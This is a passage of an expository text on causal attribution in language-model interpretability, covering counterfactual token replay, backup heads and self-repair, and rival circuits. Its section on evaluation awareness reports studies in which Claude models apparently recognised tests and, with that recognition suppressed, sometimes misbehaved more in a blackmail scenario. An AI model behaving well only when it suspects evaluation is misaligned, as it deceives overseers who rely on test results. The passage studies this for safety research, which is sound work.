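All three samplers produce each token at the same rates before and after ablation, so no experiment on the rates can distinguish them. Oberst and Sontag argue for counterfactual stability, a condition under which the outcome can change to a different token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. This rules out the switch to token 3, which became less likely while token 2's probability stayed the same. The Gumbel method satisfies the condition.

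Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are only two possible outcomes. If dangerous advice were a single yes-or-no token with probabilities of 20% and 16%, Gumbel replay would therefore put the probability of necessity at exactly 20%. That exact figure depends on assuming monotonicity, which cannot be inferred from the rates.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, defend the choice with a classic model from psychology. In that model, a person adds independent random noise to the appeal of each option and picks the highest. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens this way, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax. They acknowledge that other methods also satisfy counterfactual stability and may give different answers. They also cite Chatzi and colleagues, who found that Gumbel replay stays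 closer to the original text than the method that uses stretches of a line. This is expected from a method that resists unnecessary changes, but it doesn't prove that the replayed text is what the model would have produced.

An investigator has one advantage over a doctor: the sampler is software, so the investigator can read its code and may be able to recover the random seed. But if the code assigns each token a stretch of a line and picks a random point on it, the replayed result may depend on the order in which the vocabulary lists its tokens. The replay would then be accurate about the program but explain very little about the component. For attribution, the change in the token's probability is usually more informative than the replayed token.

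### When one token changes the rest

In a longer answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small change spreads quickly, as Ravfogel and colleagues show. They used the editing method MEMIT to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The edited model wrote "Rome" in 54.6% of the replays and still wrote "Paris" in the rest.

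The replays often changed other details as well. One replay changed the Louvre's founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, its location from Paris to Rome, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Even with the most precise kind of intervention the researchers tested, the edited model's text differed from the original by roughly 10% to 15% on Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre. They attributed much of this drift to small differences in token choice that accumulate as the text goes on.

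The edit could have produced the pope in two ways. It may have changed how the model represents the Louvre's history, or it may only have changed "Paris" to "Rome", after which any model would have named a Roman founder. To find out which, one could write "Rome" into the sentence by hand and let the unedited model continue. If it names popes as often as the edited model does, the edit probably affected the founder only by changing the city in the text.

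The same thing can happen with any component. Suppose a component is active only while the model writes "Certainly" at the start of an answer to a harmful request, and the model then complies because the answer begins that way. If researchers ablate the component while the model writes the harmful instructions, nothing changes, although the model might have refused without that first word. In a transformer, a component can also affect later tokens through the activations it leaves at earlier positions, which attention heads can read. Researchers can isolate this second route by keeping the text fixed and ablating the component at the earlier position.

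Long answers also weaken the connection between the original and its replay. If the text diverges early enough, whether the replay contains dangerous advice may have little to do with whether the original did. The medical-advice example is then close to the second row of the first table, where 84% of the dangerous answers "depended" on the component. But a trivial change, such as replacing one word of the prompt with a synonym, could produce a figure almost as high. If the change left the rate at 20% but made the outcomes unrelated, 80% of the dangerous answers would disappear on replay, and an equal number would appear where the original answer was safe. The original word would have been necessary for most of the dangerous answers in the but-for sense, without making dangerous advice any more likely.

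For a long answer, the investigator needs to show both that the replay came out differently and that the component raised the probability of the behaviour from the point where it acted.

### Token, decision or transcript

In the claim "The component caused this output", "output" can mean a token, a decision or a whole transcript. A claim about a token takes the preceding text as given and concerns the next token sampled. The investigator reruns the model on that text with and without the component and compares the token's probability in each case.

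A model can word the same decision, such as refusing a request or sending a threat, in many ways, so the decision's probability is the total probability of all the texts that count as that decision. Researchers estimate it by sampling many continuations from a chosen point and sorting them by decision. A component's measured effect can depend on that starting point. If the model has already written "I will send the threat", removing the component at that stage may have no effect, even if it strongly influenced the model one paragraph earlier.

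A claim about a transcript concerns its exact words, and nearly every component passes the but-for test for exact words. Suppose we replay a 200-token answer with one component ablated, and each token has a 1% chance of changing if no earlier token has changed. The chance that the whole answer stays the same is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, the component was necessary for the transcript, although ablating it may have changed only a comma.

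Most people who ask about a transcript want to know about a decision in it. An investigator should therefore say which decision, what would count as a different decision, and where in the text the intervention starts. Without these details, two people can correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether a component caused the output.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers now use interventions on internal representations to judge whether their safety tests are trustworthy. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being evaluated.

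Interpretability work in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* addressed this possibility. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These representations were active when Sonnet 4.5 read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them with steering, the model became much less likely to say that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more often.

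This is good evidence that the representations can affect behaviour. Its implications for one transcript depend on the rates and on whether the transcript is good or bad. Suppose, for illustration, that on some test the ordinary model misbehaves in 2% of runs and the suppressed model in 7%. For a good transcript from the ordinary model, we compare the rates of good behaviour, 98% and 93%, and find that the probability of necessity lies between 5.1% and 7.1%. At least 92 out of 100 good transcripts would therefore have been good even with the representations suppressed. The range is narrow because the ordinary model rarely misbehaves, so suppression could have changed only a few runs from bad to good.

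A bad transcript from the suppressed model has at least a 71% chance of having depended on the suppression. Both figures follow from the same pair of rates. The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaves well because it has recognised the test, but it would be wrong to tell readers that this explains a particular good transcript. The figures are also averages over the whole test, and on a particular prompt the good behaviour might depend on the representations every time.

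The representations alone don't establish awareness. Steering may push a representation below its normal range, and a concept such as "fake or suspicious content" also applies to phishing emails. The drop in stated suspicion also doesn't show that the suspicion kept the model honest, because the suppression may have affected the words and the behaviour separately. In the Mythos 5 reruns, the two did not change together. One could test the effect of the stated suspicion by deleting that sentence from the transcript and resampling the rest.

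In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model talks about being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. The second finding is an association, so it does not show that the model acts on the distinction. Anthropic adds that evaluation awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

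A modest average effect is reassuring about good transcripts but not about bad ones. Suppose suppressing the relevant representations raises the rate of misbehaviour from 3% to 4%. A good transcript from the ordinary model then has at most a 4.1% chance of having depended on them. For a bad transcript, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because suppression might have prevented none of those failures, or all of them while causing a slightly larger number of new ones. To learn more about a particular failure, an investigator would have to sample from the point just before the model committed to it, both with the representations intact and with them suppressed.

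## Backup components that take over when one is removed

Head B in the toy network writes nothing until somebody removes head A, and then it produces the whole score for "Mary". Real models contain heads that behave similarly. Wang and colleagues found some in GPT-2 Small while checking whether their circuit for the Mary task was complete.

### Name movers and their backups

In that circuit, three name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to the logits, holding all other attention heads at their original values. Each kind of head in the circuit had several members, so they removed all three name movers together to see whether they had overlooked any copies. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This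 average preserves the fact that the head outputs a name but removes the information about which name.

The average logit gap between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. From that ablation result alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model to find out what was producing the answer instead. They found that different heads now affected the logits directly, and called the eight with the strongest effects "backup name movers".

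Some of the backups were already active in the intact model. Four of the eight closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Some may therefore have already been adding a little to "Mary", which would make the case a mixture of preemption and overdetermination. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that on more general text the backups can move names without any ablation. These heads act as backups on one kind of sentence but may be the main heads moving names on another.

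### Direct effect and total effect

Removing the name movers measured their total effect, while path patching came closer to measuring their direct effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both for a single prompt. The total effect is the single-prompt ablation effect described earlier, which lets every later component respond. In the same notation, the direct effect adds one condition:

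$$\text{direct effect} = m(\text{ordinary run}) - m(c \leftarrow b,\; \text{later components} \leftarrow \text{actual values})$$

This freezes the later components at their values from the ordinary run, so only component c's own contribution to the logits changes.

Suppose head H adds 3 to the gap between "Mary" and "John". A later head K adds nothing while H is active, but adds 2 if H writes nothing. The rest of the model subtracts 1.

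| Run | H | K | Rest | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Mary |
| H set to 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Mary |
| H set to 0, K frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | John |

Removing component H lowers the logit by only 1, although H contributed 3, because backup component K makes up the other 2. If K is held fixed when H is removed, the logit falls by the full 3 and the model's answer changes.

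Halpern's definition of an actual cause uses the same step, so the last row makes H a cause. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate for its loss. They suggest that actual causality may help answer this, and in this example it identifies H.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with the layer's output on other prompts.

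On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also break later layers that rely on it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

Removing an attention layer had less effect than expected, partly because a later attention layer took over. In the examples shown in "The Hydra Effect", layer 20 contributed much more after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLP layers also responded. They normally lower the score of the model's top token, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was gone.

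At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they jointly restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, a layer that contributed 3 logits directly would cost about 0.9 to remove. (The paper also gives a figure of 92% for layer 23, but this is how much of the variance in the later layers' changes the compensation explains. It doesn't mean that 92% of the effect came back.)

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with spare components. DeepMind's model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues could only conjecture why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use.

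### How repair varies from token to token

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost from the output when the head is removed, which is 2 in the example above. They found it in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage on average.

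They consider this fairly good news for circuit discovery, because some heads matter so much more than others that even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones belong in the circuit. It is less reassuring for explaining a single output, because self-repair varies widely between tokens and averages hide that variation. The same head's self-repair could be negligible on one token and larger than its direct effect on another. In the second case, removing a head that had promoted the right token made the model favour that token more, so an investigator who relied on ablation would get the sign of the head's contribution wrong.

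One head in Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but across 5,000 tokens that effect had no clear relation to how much removing the head changed the logit. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct an ablation on a particular prompt. The investigator has to measure both effects on that prompt.

### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair needs no other component to step in. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream usually shrinks the scale factor by which the model divides the stream, so everything that remains counts for more. If S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and the head's direct effect drops from DE to zero, then

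$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution, even though no other component changed its output.

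Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M because no later head or MLP could respond. The effect was strongest when they replaced a head's output with zero, and removing a helpful head this way sometimes raised the correct token's logit. For another head in that layer, they looked at the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The factor shrank on 100% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, 98.75% when they used an average, and 90.66% when they used the head's output on unrelated text.

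They estimate that rescaling accounts for about 30%, but in one place this means 30% of the head's direct effect and in others up to 30% of the self-repair. In the example with H, the first would be 0.9 logits and the second 0.6. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they warn against treating the number as precise. Rescaling multiplies the contributions to both names by the same number, so it can widen or narrow the gap between "Mary" and "John" but can hardly reverse it. A backup head is therefore more likely than rescaling to hide the fact that an answer depended on a component.

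### Taking over or letting up

The late MLP layers in Chinchilla compensated largely by suppressing the token less. Rushing and Nanda traced the same kind of response to a few neurons. They removed a late head in Llama-7B on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, then examined the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. In over 40% of cases, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Such neurons had often been suppressing the correct token before the head was removed. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

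When a component is removed, a later one may take over its role or only stop counteracting it, and the difference matters for attribution. In an example of the second case, a head N replaces K. N writes −2 while H is active and nothing otherwise, and the rest of the model contributes 1.

| Run | H | N | Rest | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | Mary |
| H set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Mary |
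| H set to 0, N frozen at −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 | John |

The gaps are all the same as in the network with K, so H again has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1. In this network, however, H triggered a penalty of 2 in the ordinary run, so its net contribution was 1. The rest of the model already favoured "Mary". Ablation therefore gives the right figure, and freezing overstates H's contribution, much as Halpern's definition wrongly credits the antidote that provoked the poisoning.

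The investigator can tell the two networks apart by checking what the later head wrote in the ordinary run, which was 0 for K and −2 for N. The investigator can also remove the later head after removing H, which lowers the logit by 2 in K's network and leaves it unchanged in N's.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives opposition between components a larger role than early accounts of backups did. It argues that much apparent self-repair is only "semblance", in which a later component already opposes an earlier one in the intact model, and deleting the earlier one removes that opposition. The paper tests this on four instruction-tuned models and on the Mary circuit. It also offers a reason why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer: the usual measure of direct effect becomes less reliable further from the output.

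In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition between layers by comparing the vectors that neighbouring layers write in ordinary runs, rather than starting from the logits. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions. GPT-2, the source of the best-known backup heads, didn't show this pattern.

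Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most clearly in the early layers. So a layer that normally opposes its neighbour can partly replace it. They caution that removing a layer's output puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and that this reversal may be unrelated to the corrections the next layer ordinarily makes. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

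Backup components can also take over while opposing components weaken. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they did, the backup heads contributed more, and the opposition from copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of tokens the model is about to copy, fell almost to zero.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to find backups by measuring how much each head matters when ablated, removing the main heads, and measuring again. The heads whose importance grows most are the candidates. On the Mary task, freezing these heads after removing the main ones sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. By itself, that result would fit either K or N, since freezing gives the same gap in both tables. But a head whose removal matters only after the main heads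 are gone looks more like K. The method also beat random choices of heads at completing circuits in eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families.

### What freezing costs

Freezing puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. In the first table, K stays inactive even though H has written nothing, which would normally activate K. This does little harm to the arithmetic if the investigator freezes everything after H, including the scale factor, because no later component has to process the unusual combination. With a zero baseline, the result is H's direct contribution to the logits. Partial freezing is riskier. Path patching as Wang and colleagues use it keeps the attention heads fixed but lets the MLPs respond, so the MLPs may receive a mixture of activations that no real prompt produces.

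Freezing everything also misses any effect H has through other components, as direct logit attribution does. The investigator needs to freeze the backups but not the components that normally carry H's effect, and so has to know which are which. Separating them may be impossible if one head plays both roles.

A large effect measured with all other components frozen shows that a head contributed to the output, but the model may still perform well without that head. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on attention design, describes activation patching as replacing one head's output while all other components stay at their clean values, and treats a large drop as a sign that the head is indispensable. The name movers, for example, have a large direct effect, yet removing all three caused a 5% drop.

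### Clearing a component or blaming its backup

Because backups can take over, a component can be mainly responsible for an output even if ablating it changes nothing. If the component's direct contribution is also close to zero and no later component changes when it is removed, then it probably did little on that prompt, at least relative to the chosen baseline. If its direct contribution is large, the investigator should look for later components that change between the ordinary and ablated runs, then repeat the ablation with the likely backups frozen.

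The opposite mistake is to attribute the original output to a backup that acted only after the main component was removed. Suppose an engineer removes H because the model has been giving a harmful answer, then finds that K now produces the same answer. The engineer will have to deal with both heads to repair the model, but K wrote 0 in the original run, so it had no part in the answer that prompted the investigation. If a backup was already partly active, as some of the backup name movers may have been, its share of the original answer is what it wrote in that run, even if it can write more when the main heads are missing.

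## Rival circuits that fit the same behaviour

Backup heads give a damaged model another route to the same answer. Researchers can also find several circuits for one behaviour in an undamaged model, and each may pass the usual tests. If two of these circuits share few connections, an investigator who attributes an answer to one needs a reason not to attribute it to the other.

### Three tests for a circuit

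In "Interpretability in the Wild", Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let F be average performance on a task, such as the mean logit gap between the right and wrong names. F(M) is the full model's performance, and F(C) is the performance of circuit C with everything outside it ablated. Adding ∖K means the researcher also ablates the set of components K.

1. Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
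2. Completeness: removing any part of the circuit affects the circuit and the model about equally, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K inside C.
3. Minimality: every component matters in some condition. For each v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

In the toy network, head A writes 2, and head B writes 2 only if A writes 0. The circuit {A} is faithful, but so is {B}, because ablating A makes B write 2. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful even if it contributed nothing in the ordinary run. Both circuits fail the completeness test. For example, removing A leaves nothing in the circuit {A}, while the full model still gets 2 from B. Only {A, B} passes all three tests, and it includes B, which was idle when the model answered, so even a circuit that passes every test only lists components that can produce the behaviour.

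A circuit should include every component that matters to the behaviour (completeness) and no others (minimality). If adding a component never hurts performance, only one set of components can meet both requirements exactly. In practice, some components work against others and researchers accept approximate matches, so rival circuits can still pass both tests.

Researchers also rarely run the full completeness test, because a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets to check, or about 67 million. They usually remove the whole circuit and check that performance collapses, and report the circuit's size instead of testing minimality. Very different circuits can pass these simpler tests.

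### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria ever single out one explanation. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. If several incompatible explanations meet it, the evidence narrows the answer only to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish.

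To count the members of such a class, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and measured its circuit error,

$$\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

where S(x) is the subnetwork's answer to input x, g(x) is the full network's answer, and n is the number of inputs. The sum counts the inputs on which they agree. They found 85 circuits with zero error.

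Next they looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7 instead. Either reading is acceptable if the gates after it can also be read consistently. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

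The choice of reading affects how one can explain a single output. When exactly one input is true, the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off. The explanation "The network answered 'true' because this gate was on" can then be given on the OR reading but is false on the AND reading, even though the activation is 0.5 on both.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that respond to interventions as an algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

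These counts overstate how many mechanisms there are in the ordinary sense. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the circuit search tests faithfulness but not completeness. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also doubted that having one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

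The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. But it fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. If both trends held for language models, their much larger size would increase the number of interpretations, while the far greater number of tasks they learn would reduce it. In a network somewhat larger than the logic-gate ones, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

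### Two circuits for "Mary"

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in real language models, mainly GPT-2 Small. They studied sheaves, their term for circuits that can do a task when all connections outside the circuit carry zero.

Their search gives each of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,500 connections an adjustable score. It then trains the scores to favour sets of connections that give the right answers, are small, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit R, Chen and colleagues search again with an added penalty:

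$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here |E| is the number of connections in the model, l_e is the score of connection e, and σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty rises when the new search favours connections already in R.

On the Mary task, this produced the following pair:

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
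| Accuracy by itself | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Without the penalty, the overlap is much higher, at 18.5% for two searches on the Mary task that differed only in their random starting points.

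The 4.1% figure also understates how alike the circuits are, because they mostly use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. Measured by components, their overlap is 64.2%. An investigator will therefore find less disagreement about which heads mattered than about which connections did.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that rivals exist, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments. They argue that a large network has so many subsets of connections that two of them must affect the output in nearly the same way. This assumes that the connections' effects add up, which is doubtful when a circuit discards 96% of them. The argument also works only if there are more subsets than distinguishable results. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable connections and thus at most 2¹⁵⁶ subsets, while the proof's bound on the number of results at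 least doubles with each added prompt. With 156 or more prompts, the counting no longer guarantees that any two subsets have nearly the same effect. Even if two subsets do, both might do the task badly.

### Whether the intact model relies on them

If a circuit performs the task with everything else set to zero, that result shows only that the circuit can perform it. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the rival circuits, unlike backup heads, are "already present and active during standard model operation".

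Their evidence is the last row of the table, where removing either circuit reduces accuracy to slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Each circuit therefore seems to contain connections that the model needs. However, the search rewarded circuits whose removal ruins performance, which partly explains this result. It would also help to know how much removing 1,158 random connections lowers accuracy.

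The same row is evidence against the two circuits being independent mechanisms. Removing circuit 1 leaves 1,193 of circuit 2's 1,289 connections in place. If both circuits had been doing the task in the intact model, circuit 2 should have been able to continue doing it. Either both circuits need the 96 connections they share, or circuit 2 works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Removing only the 1,062 connections unique to circuit 1 would help distinguish between these explanations.

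Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that rival circuits depend heavily on the connections they share. In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, they found circuits averaging about 930 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20, which they took as evidence against a common core. Yet those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieved 86.7%. When the researchers deleted those three from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, so a typical circuit depends on these shared connections for nearly all its advantage over guessing.

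Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three is indispensable, because the full model stays at least 99.8% accurate when any one of them is removed. They also searched for circuits without any of the three. They found none above 80% accuracy on a mixture of sentences with either name order, but when they treated the two orders as separate tasks, they found sparse circuits that worked well for each.

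The three connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Cutting any link breaks the chain, so the 99.8% means that the intact model doesn't depend on the chain in the but-for sense. Cutting two links reduces accuracy to about 31%, but since one cut already breaks the chain, the further damage must come from other routes that use these connections. The chain also fails the full completeness test, because removing one link stops it from carrying information about the names to the output but barely affects the full model's performance.

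Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and the head in this chain is one of them. In the intact model, it lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct name. In the three-connection circuit, the inputs that normally guide its attention are zero, so it presumably attends equally to every word. Since "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower "John" about twice as much, and the circuit would favour "Mary". If this is right, the circuit finds the correct name by a method that the intact model does not use.

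The experiments show that GPT-2 Small contains many subgraphs that can do the task, but not that it uses many of them at once.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuits can look different and still compute the same thing. In the paper's main task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model must then produce the target word, because that word followed the same five words the first time.

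The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control set drawn from all four. They then ran ACDC, a search that removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes. They ran it three times on each of the five word sets in each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

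In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits found for rare and common words came from rerunning the search on fresh examples. Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37%, and circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%.

To find out what the differing connections did, Makou and colleagues then started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The average gain on the other conditions was between 81% and 97% as large as the gain on that band. Specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band.

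A smaller core of connections found in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy. In every model above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

A method that never finds real differences would produce the same pattern, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs. The same pipeline then found circuits that overlapped by 21% between rules, compared with 79% between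 runs on the same rule. Adding connections from one rule's circuit did not help on the other rule.

This control makes the main result much more convincing, and the shared core is good evidence that the circuits' differences are mostly dispensable. It is harder to show that the circuits all perform the same computation. Two calculators that multiply by different methods would pass each other's tests, so success across bands doesn't prove that two circuits use one method. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands made the answer follow the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters. But the swap worked best late in the network, where the activation may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model found it.

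### Rare words and reversed names

Using ACC++, Franco and colleagues found that the order of the names in a sentence changes which signals reach the same name mover head. This need not contradict the finding of one mechanism for all word frequencies, because reversing two names changes which clues are available, while replacing common words with rare ones leaves the structure of the copying task unchanged.

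The studies also worked at different levels of detail. Makou and colleagues recorded whether a connection between two components belonged to a circuit, making one decision for all token positions. They did not examine which direction in activation space carried the information. A connection could therefore carry different signals on two kinds of prompt and look identical in their analysis. Their positive control doesn't show whether they would have noticed such a difference, because its two rules used entirely different groups of components.

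To reconcile the findings, one could identify a circuit for each name order and test it on sentences with the other order. If both circuits work on both orders, the different signals are probably different inputs to one general mechanism. If each fails on the other's sentences, it makes more sense to describe them as two mechanisms. One could also trace the signals for common and rare words to see whether they differ inside the shared connections.

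When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits without the three-connection chain, they found a good circuit for each name order but none for both. A circuit that handled both would have succeeded in the mixed search, so the ones they found may be specific to one order. However, a failed search is weak evidence, and these circuits did the task with everything else set to zero, which may not reflect how the model normally handles either order.

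### Scores that change with the test

Whether a circuit counts as a rival depends on how researchers score it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) studied published circuits for the Mary task and two other tasks. They found that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation method often changed the faithfulness score significantly.

One such choice is whether to keep individual connections or whole components. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, a strict test keeps only that connection, while a looser one keeps everything the head sends to the rest of the network. Makou and colleagues compared these tests on the connections common to all five conditions. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy was about 12% on the strict test and about 97% on the looser one. Somebody who used only the looser test would conclude that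 these shared connections explained almost all of the behaviour.

The ablation baseline also affects which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the Mary task with the same threshold and two baselines. The average circuit had about 353 connections when removed connections carried values from another prompt, and about 2,195 when they carried zero. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits performed well when removed connections carried values from scrambled prompts. When those connections carried zero, the circuits' accuracy fell to nearly zero in the larger models, so they would not count as working circuits by Chen and colleagues' standard.

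Nor does a high faithfulness score always mean a close match. A common version of the score divides the circuit's performance by the model's, after subtracting the performance of an empty circuit from both:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect match gives a score of 1, but the score can be higher. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M on one kind of ambiguous sentence. The circuit favoured one continuation much more strongly than the model did, probably because the search had left out components that opposed that continuation. As the circuit included more features, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly. If those missing components were active on a particular prompt, an attribution based on the circuit would exaggerate how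 strongly the model favoured its answer.

### Testing a circuit on one prompt

Even a circuit that scores exactly 1 can be far off on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit gap is 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's gap is 5 on one and 1 on the other. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 1 even though it is off by 2 on each prompt.

When faithfulness means average accuracy, a circuit that is faithful on a whole dataset need not be equally faithful on any particular prompt in it, although Chen and colleagues state in an appendix that it is. Their three-connection circuit is 86.7% accurate, so it gets roughly one prompt in eight wrong, and on those prompts it cannot explain why the full model answered correctly.

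An adversarial test looks for such failures by searching for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model disagree most. According to Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the published circuit for the Mary task can fail systematically on certain kinds of input, including harmless ones, so the failures aren't limited to strange prompts.

Rival circuits can also disagree on individual prompts. In Makou and colleagues' models above 70 million parameters, two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 78% to 93% of examples. Two circuits can have nearly the same overall accuracy while failing on different examples.

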